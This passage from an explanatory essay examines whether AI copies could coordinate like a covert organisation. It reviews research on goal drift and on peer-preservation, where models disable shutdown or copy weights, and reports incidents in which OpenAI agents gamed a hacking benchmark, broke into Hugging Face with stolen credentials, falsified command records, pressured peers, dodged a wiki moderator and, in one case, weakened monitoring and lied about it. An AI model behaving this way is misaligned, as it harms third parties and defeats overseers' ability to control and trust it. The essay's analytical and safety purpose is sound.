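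On two sets of questions, letting the agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 75% to 36%, while increasing a team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The larger teams reasoned better but were more likely to suppress a correct answer that only a minority held. If only one hidden copy noticed a new defence, it might likewise fail to convince the others, even if its warning reached them safely.

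Some lists of team failures may not apply to copies on separate machines. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares its own list with an earlier one based on agents that shared a workspace. Some problems on the earlier list, such as losing the history of a shared conversation, do not arise when each agent has its own context. Other problems appear only when agents have private information or serve different people.

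### Whether copies keep the same goal

Copies that start with the same goal may not keep it. Goal drift is an AI agent's tendency to move away from its original instructions over a long task. *Technical Report* (2025) found some drift in every agent it tested, in runs of more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text). It attributed the drift partly to the agents' growing tendency to repeat earlier patterns.

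Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. An AI agent managed investments with instructions to maximize profit, while messages and news pressed it to reduce emissions instead. The drift score was the fraction of its money that the agent invested against its instructions.

Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, giving them its whole history as context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

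This measures preferences, and it shows a drawback of communication that Shapiro's models leave out. A copy that shares its notes can pass on a mistaken aim along with useful facts, so one copy's drift could spread to many others. The danger would depend on the model and the task. Menon and colleagues found different results in a simulated emergency room.

They also tested whether a model would follow a new goal after working towards the opposite one. The same model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to favour lower emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but a version of Sonnet that reasoned before acting usually succeeded.

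In a covert group, this would look like disobedience. A leader might risk sending a new order and then find that a copy kept following the old plan because of what was already in its context. The cause would not be greed or disloyalty, so a threat would probably not help.

GPT-5-mini drifted when its instructions did not explicitly require it to use its whole budget, including shares it already held, and stopped drifting when they did. Identical copies could therefore pursue a vague goal imperfectly even if none of them had changed its mind. These tests all measure what models did, which may differ from the preferences they would state. Hao and Ho's work on self-concept comes closer to testing stated preferences, but it changed the models by training them.

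### Whether models protect each other

A group whose members protect one another is less vulnerable to informers. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown. The researchers told each model about its past interactions with the other AI but never told it to protect that AI.

All eight models sometimes did so anyway, by introducing deliberate errors, disabling shutdown processes, pretending to comply or copying the other model's weights elsewhere. The rate reached 99% in some conditions and was higher when the other AI had been cooperative. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one scenario, in which a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

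These results concern one model protecting another, so they do not show that a model would favour its own copies. Menon and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that more advanced models may recognize their own writing and prefer it to that of other models. This tendency could lead copies to trust each other more readily, but it could also make them more likely to accept a forgery or repeat a shared mistake.

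Mutual protection would not always give a leader more control. The models in the experiment protected the other AI in violation of their instructions, even when they recognized it as uncooperative. Copies with the same tendency might hide a disobedient copy from a leader who wanted to delete it. They might also expose themselves by trying to rescue a copy that defenders had found.

### A reason to hide, enough time and an opponent

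None of these experiments puts copies in the position of a covert organization. Shirnin and Kudelya gave the sender a reason to hide, but each game lasted only one exchange and a flagged text had no further consequences. Nakamura and colleagues provided a private channel, but their agents made a single round of choices and lost nothing if someone read their messages. The coding agents in *CooperBench* had up to 100 actions each but no opponent. Menon and colleagues studied longer runs under pressure, but with only one AI agent working at a time.

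Few of the experiments let copies decide whether a message was worth sending. The sender in *For Your Eyes Only* had to write something. Agents in *CooperBench* could stay silent, but the only drawback of talking was that it used up steps. In Shapiro's models, a leader stops sending orders once the security risk passes a certain level, but none of these studies varied that risk to test whether copies would do the same.

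A better test would place copies of one model on separate machines for several days, give them a common aim and let each discover different facts. A monitor would remove any copies it detected. The researchers would vary how likely it was to notice a message and compare the copies with a group that could communicate safely. If the copies sent fewer messages as detection became more likely, and made more mistakes as a result, they would face the security-control tradeoff despite sharing a goal. If their performance hardly changed, they would have found a way to avoid the tradeoff that most human groups lack.

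## What 1,200 AI agents did on a hidden message board

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents inside OpenAI spent several days on shared projects that no human had asked for. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their messages and much of their reasoning survive, so investigators could study how the agents organized themselves in more detail than is possible for most human groups.

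Starting on July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's developers meant every target to be breakable this way, but they estimate that 30% to 40% are not. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all used the same service for downloading software. Some agents that were looking for a way to cheat on impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents on that service.

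On the evening of July 8, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 posted a request for ideas on the service. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the agents OpenAI was running never found this message board. Those that did usually had an impossible task and had already started looking for a way around it, so they may have been more willing to break rules than other copies of the same models.

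The messages were strings of capitals and abbreviations, but newcomers often seemed to understand them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared a lot of context because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

### How the investigators worked

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works out what to do. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to July 13.

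About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public, though the investigators could not rule out that a few agents ran on other models. The group was therefore mostly, but not entirely, made up of copies of one AI.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators warn that they may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. They also could not rule out that the AI agents had lied to them.

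OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their agreement with the company also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That training may explain some of the cooperation, and copies of a differently trained model might cooperate less.

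### One coordinator among many

Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But the agents expected the scorer, the automated system that graded them, to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. To solve this common problem, they began a large research effort to make cheating look legitimate.

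About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841. Its much larger budget let it work for longer, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The second agent became the board's main coordinator. It reasoned that it should delegate rather than "own everything", and complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of all assignments on the board on July 9, about 5% by July 11, and about 10% over its active periods. These agents often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received an assignment that could be traced back to the coordinator. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

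In one project, the coordinator appointed a series of agents to find out how the scorer worked. They recruited volunteers, and several other agents gave technical help to one of the most promising volunteers, who sent back the first part of the command that ran the scorer. No single agent could have done this, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer.

The leaders Shapiro describes need orders and the threat of punishment because their operatives may prefer a different target. This coordinator could appeal to an aim the others already had. Each agent was trying to pass its own task, so their goals were not strictly identical, but a general method of cheating would have helped every agent whose task was impossible. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding (agents benefiting from the common effort without contributing) and only a few cases of agents trading favours.

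The work also did not need much central control, because one agent's success would be enough for everyone once it reached the board.

### Holds, vetoes and owners

Hundreds of agents were using the same tools and files, and they soon got in each other's way. They developed a small vocabulary to deal with this. An agent could be the "owner" of a job or file, post HOLD or STOP to keep others from interfering, and post VETO to block a proposal.

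These rules sometimes worked well. One team kept an important file that only one agent, its owner, was supposed to change. The file disappeared and the owner did not answer. Another agent had a backup but hesitated to use it, asking, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It checked how a teammate had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked it.

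At other times the rules failed. One agent proposed something with higher stakes, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied. Another found that someone had changed its files despite its HOLD, so a job it had prepared would do the wrong thing. It suspected that whoever changed them was reckless or malicious.

The agents also invented some of the same things independently. On July 9, one agent set up a personal mailbox because the main list of messages had become too long, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, a different agent solved the same problem the same way, apparently without knowing about the first mailbox. Other agents adopted the idea this time. Similar reasoning seems to have helped the two agents arrive at the same idea, but a mailbox was useful only once others knew to check it.

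On July 13, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it had not intended. Another agent worried that someone might be impersonating others on purpose, since anyone could post under any name. Agents then began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who wrote them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

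The agents needed this protection even though no defender is known to have forged anything.

### Pressure to take risks

Some projects required an agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn something. The coordinator often appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and tried to persuade them to take the risk.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that agreed to an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. A recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. The agent reasoned that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness and the value to the others favoured going ahead. It appears to have decided to go ahead, but the investigators did not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

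Another agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget. Others urged it to sacrifice its run immediately, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Some agents were less willing. The agent that first suggested a risky way of studying the scorer prepared to try it, but cancelled minutes before it submitted because it decided the danger to its own task was too great. Another agent volunteered for a test that might crash its own run, and it never posted again. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

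In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the agents acted roughly as functional decision theory would predict. Under that theory, an agent should choose as though it were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Lewis's prisoners would cooperate if they both followed it. Mowshowitz adds that recruitment and peer pressure played a part.

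The agents' willingness to take risks also has a simpler explanation. Many of the volunteers thought they were "poisoned", the board's word for an agent that the scorer would disqualify because it had already seen the shortcut flag. An agent that expects to fail anyway gives up little by helping others. Training to collaborate could also have produced this behaviour. The case shows that copies can persuade each other to accept large losses, but it does not establish that they reasoned about one another as twins.

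### How the attack spread

The attack on Hugging Face began as one line of research among several. On July 10, an agent named 38148c searched for Hugging Face credentials, found two online that still worked, and shared them with the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to read files on the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in.

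Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started. Over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. The main coordinator of the earlier research did not lead the attack. Other agents did, including the one that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and they divided the work into what they called "lanes".

An AI agent classified the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought for joining at the busiest time. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the classification in detail.

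| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Because of an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| To get their target software restarted | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

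Only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so orders explain little of the agreement. Nearly all the agents wanted the same information and had just read about the same opportunity. Their deviations from OpenAI's instructions were correlated, as one agent's discovery led hundreds to abandon their assigned tasks in the same way within hours.

The agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, and many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. This motive surprised some people who had followed the story. The technology newsletter Platformer acknowledged that the investigation had corrected an error in its earlier coverage.

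### Refusals and one veto

The agents often recognized that OpenAI had not authorized what they were doing. Some wrote that the attack was outside their task or asked themselves whether it was ethical. Few acted on these doubts. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take any part after concluding that another agent had uploaded malicious files. A second agent declined to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks, but it kept using stolen credentials.

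In the clearest case of successful opposition, an agent found that it could e-mail the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It was unsure whether this was appropriate, so it asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent complied. The veto apparently came from 38148c, the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials, so that agent objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into the company.

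The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human. They found only three to six, and none alerted one. Some decided it was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. In some cases an agent raised its concern on the board instead.

The group had about 1,200 members and no known informer. This is less impressive than it looks because, unlike al-Fadl when he went to the Americans, these agents had no obvious person to tell and no reward for informing. Copies that knew of an easy way to report misconduct might inform more often.

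### A mistake they all shared

The agents did most of this work because they feared a check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not set up. An agent could have received a perfect score by submitting the shortcut flag. The group attacked a company to find out how to fool the check, and the volunteers that thought they were disqualified gave up a real chance of passing.

The agents had each got the idea from the paper that describes ExploitGym, so talking to each other gave them little reason to doubt it. The experiments on debating teams showed a similar weakness in groups that used a single model.

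The agents did correct other mistakes. One agent predicted from very little evidence when their machines would next restart, and the others rejected the forecast once it proved wrong. But later predictions about restarts were also wrong, and one of them persuaded several agents to hurry their plans needlessly. The belief about the scorer was harder to test, because any agent that submitted the shortcut flag and passed would stop running before it could tell the others.

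Safe communication can give every copy a fact only if at least one of them already has it. It can also make a shared mistake more damaging by letting the copies act on it together.

By July 13, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer, but they had reached some milestones that the investigators think a single agent could not have. Wijk and colleagues found it difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

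### How little they hid

The agents worked hard to avoid automated checks, both at OpenAI and at Hugging Face. In at least 96 transcripts, a little over 7%, an agent deliberately falsified the record of its own commands. Every example the investigators found was a small and obvious test, and the stated purpose was to fool the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. The clearest were innocent-sounding descriptions attached to malicious files. More careful deception might have escaped the search, especially since an AI agent did the searching. In October, The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported two later incidents, in each of which a single agent weakened OpenAI's monitoring. One of the two agents then falsely denied this to a user.

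The July agents seldom tried to stay hidden from people, so they gave up little by communicating. They posted their plans, credentials and results where any member of the group could read them. In Shapiro's security constraint, their c was close to zero, and his model predicts many messages when c is that low.

A group that was really in hiding could not have communicated so much. If each of the 70,000 messages and files had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of alerting someone who would stop the group, its chance of going unnoticed would have been less than 0.1%. To have an even chance of going unnoticed, the group would have needed to keep the risk to about 1 in 100,000 per message or file.

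Communication had already exposed an earlier group. Agents at OpenAI had been using improvised boards since May. On July 4, they overloaded the software service, and it failed. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. On July 6, the company replaced the service, which erased the messages. PHASEONE10841 started the new board two days later.

One agent in the July group did consider the tradeoff, wondering whether to keep a method to itself for a while "to avoid swarm and service patch". It seems to have feared that if hundreds of others used the method, someone would notice and close the gap. A hidden copy deciding whether to warn others or stay safe would face a similar choice, except that this agent wanted to protect an opportunity rather than itself. This is only one example, and the investigators doubted that a fix would have come quickly enough to affect that agent.

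In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the incident, arguing that AI systems coordinate better than humans and much faster. The agents built a working organization in a day, so their speed is hard to dispute. But many human groups that coordinate badly could never have put 1,200 members in one conversation. A fair comparison would be with people who could talk freely, or with agents that had a strong reason to keep quiet.

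Redwood Research argues that unsanctioned coordination could make a later takeover easier even if the agents involved think only about their immediate tasks, for instance by leaving a lasting foothold inside an AI company. One of the investigators works at Redwood, so this is not an independent reading of the case. But the board did outlast many of its members. After July 13, a later group of agents found it again and adopted the practice of signing messages.

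### When the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think something outside the group ended the runs, but they do not know what. By early that day, all eleven agents that an AI analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone.

Activity related to Hugging Face then fell sharply, and most of it had died down by the time the company locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

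This is poor evidence that the leaders were essential, although it resembles a group falling apart after losing them. Many ordinary members disappeared at the same time, so the number of messages would have fallen anyway. The attack had also failed to produce what the agents were looking for. Wijk and colleagues mention both factors. Unlike the studies of drone strikes, this case has no comparison group.

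New coordinators appeared. On July 13, the agent behind the first signed message was directing others in a new attempt to break into OpenAI's own software service, and agents obtained administrator credentials for it that day. Replacing a coordinator seems to have been easy while the board survived, because any newcomer could use the notes, tools and rules there. Price's argument that secrecy makes it hard for a successor to take over would apply less to a group like this, as long as it could keep such open records.

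### Messages on a public wiki

In September, Von Arx and colleagues (2026) described an earlier, publicly visible case in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-used German wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and were looking up information on the web. They were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. Von Arx and colleagues think they were probably a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

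According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the agents began posting lists of links on May 24, and a human moderator cleaned up some of them on June 2. From June 16, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. Their tasks seem to have had time limits, so they left each other answers.

On June 19, the agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They began making backup copies with names that started with ZZZ, so that these would be deleted last. According to Von Arx and colleagues, they also impersonated the site's moderators. The agents kept posting despite the deletions, presumably because the moderator could remove their messages but could not stop the agents themselves. The posting ended on June 22, apart from a brief return on July 1 and 2. Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down.

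*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) calls this case less severe than the attack on Hugging Face but still worrying. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the task was completely harmless, so agents do not need a hacking test to start coordinating without permission. That removes one possible explanation for what happened in July. In both cases, though, the agents had a strong reason to share what they knew.

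Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many agents came to use the same obscure site. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look, so later copies knew the location from the start. If so, copies could find each other without first exchanging a message, because their weights would already encode a meeting place. Defenders with the same model might be able to find the meeting place too.

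The agents' similarity later helped people find them. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases the agents used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he and other volunteers say they have traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. Most finds are small, many have no independent confirmation, and volunteers have not linked most of the new sites to any company. OpenAI has acknowledged only the German wiki.

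Some of the other sites were just as unlikely. In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, Nolan (2026) reports that agents edited a high school teacher's chemistry wiki almost 30 times from May to July. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages, some about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. One of the researchers who found the German wiki told Nolan that the agents had tried many places and approaches.

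Captured files exposed human groups in much the same way, but these records were on public websites from the start. Outsiders still took a long time to notice them. Reuters, as quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet, and that some people at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider inquiry. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Von Arx and colleagues published their findings on September 4, more than ten weeks after most of the posting had stopped.
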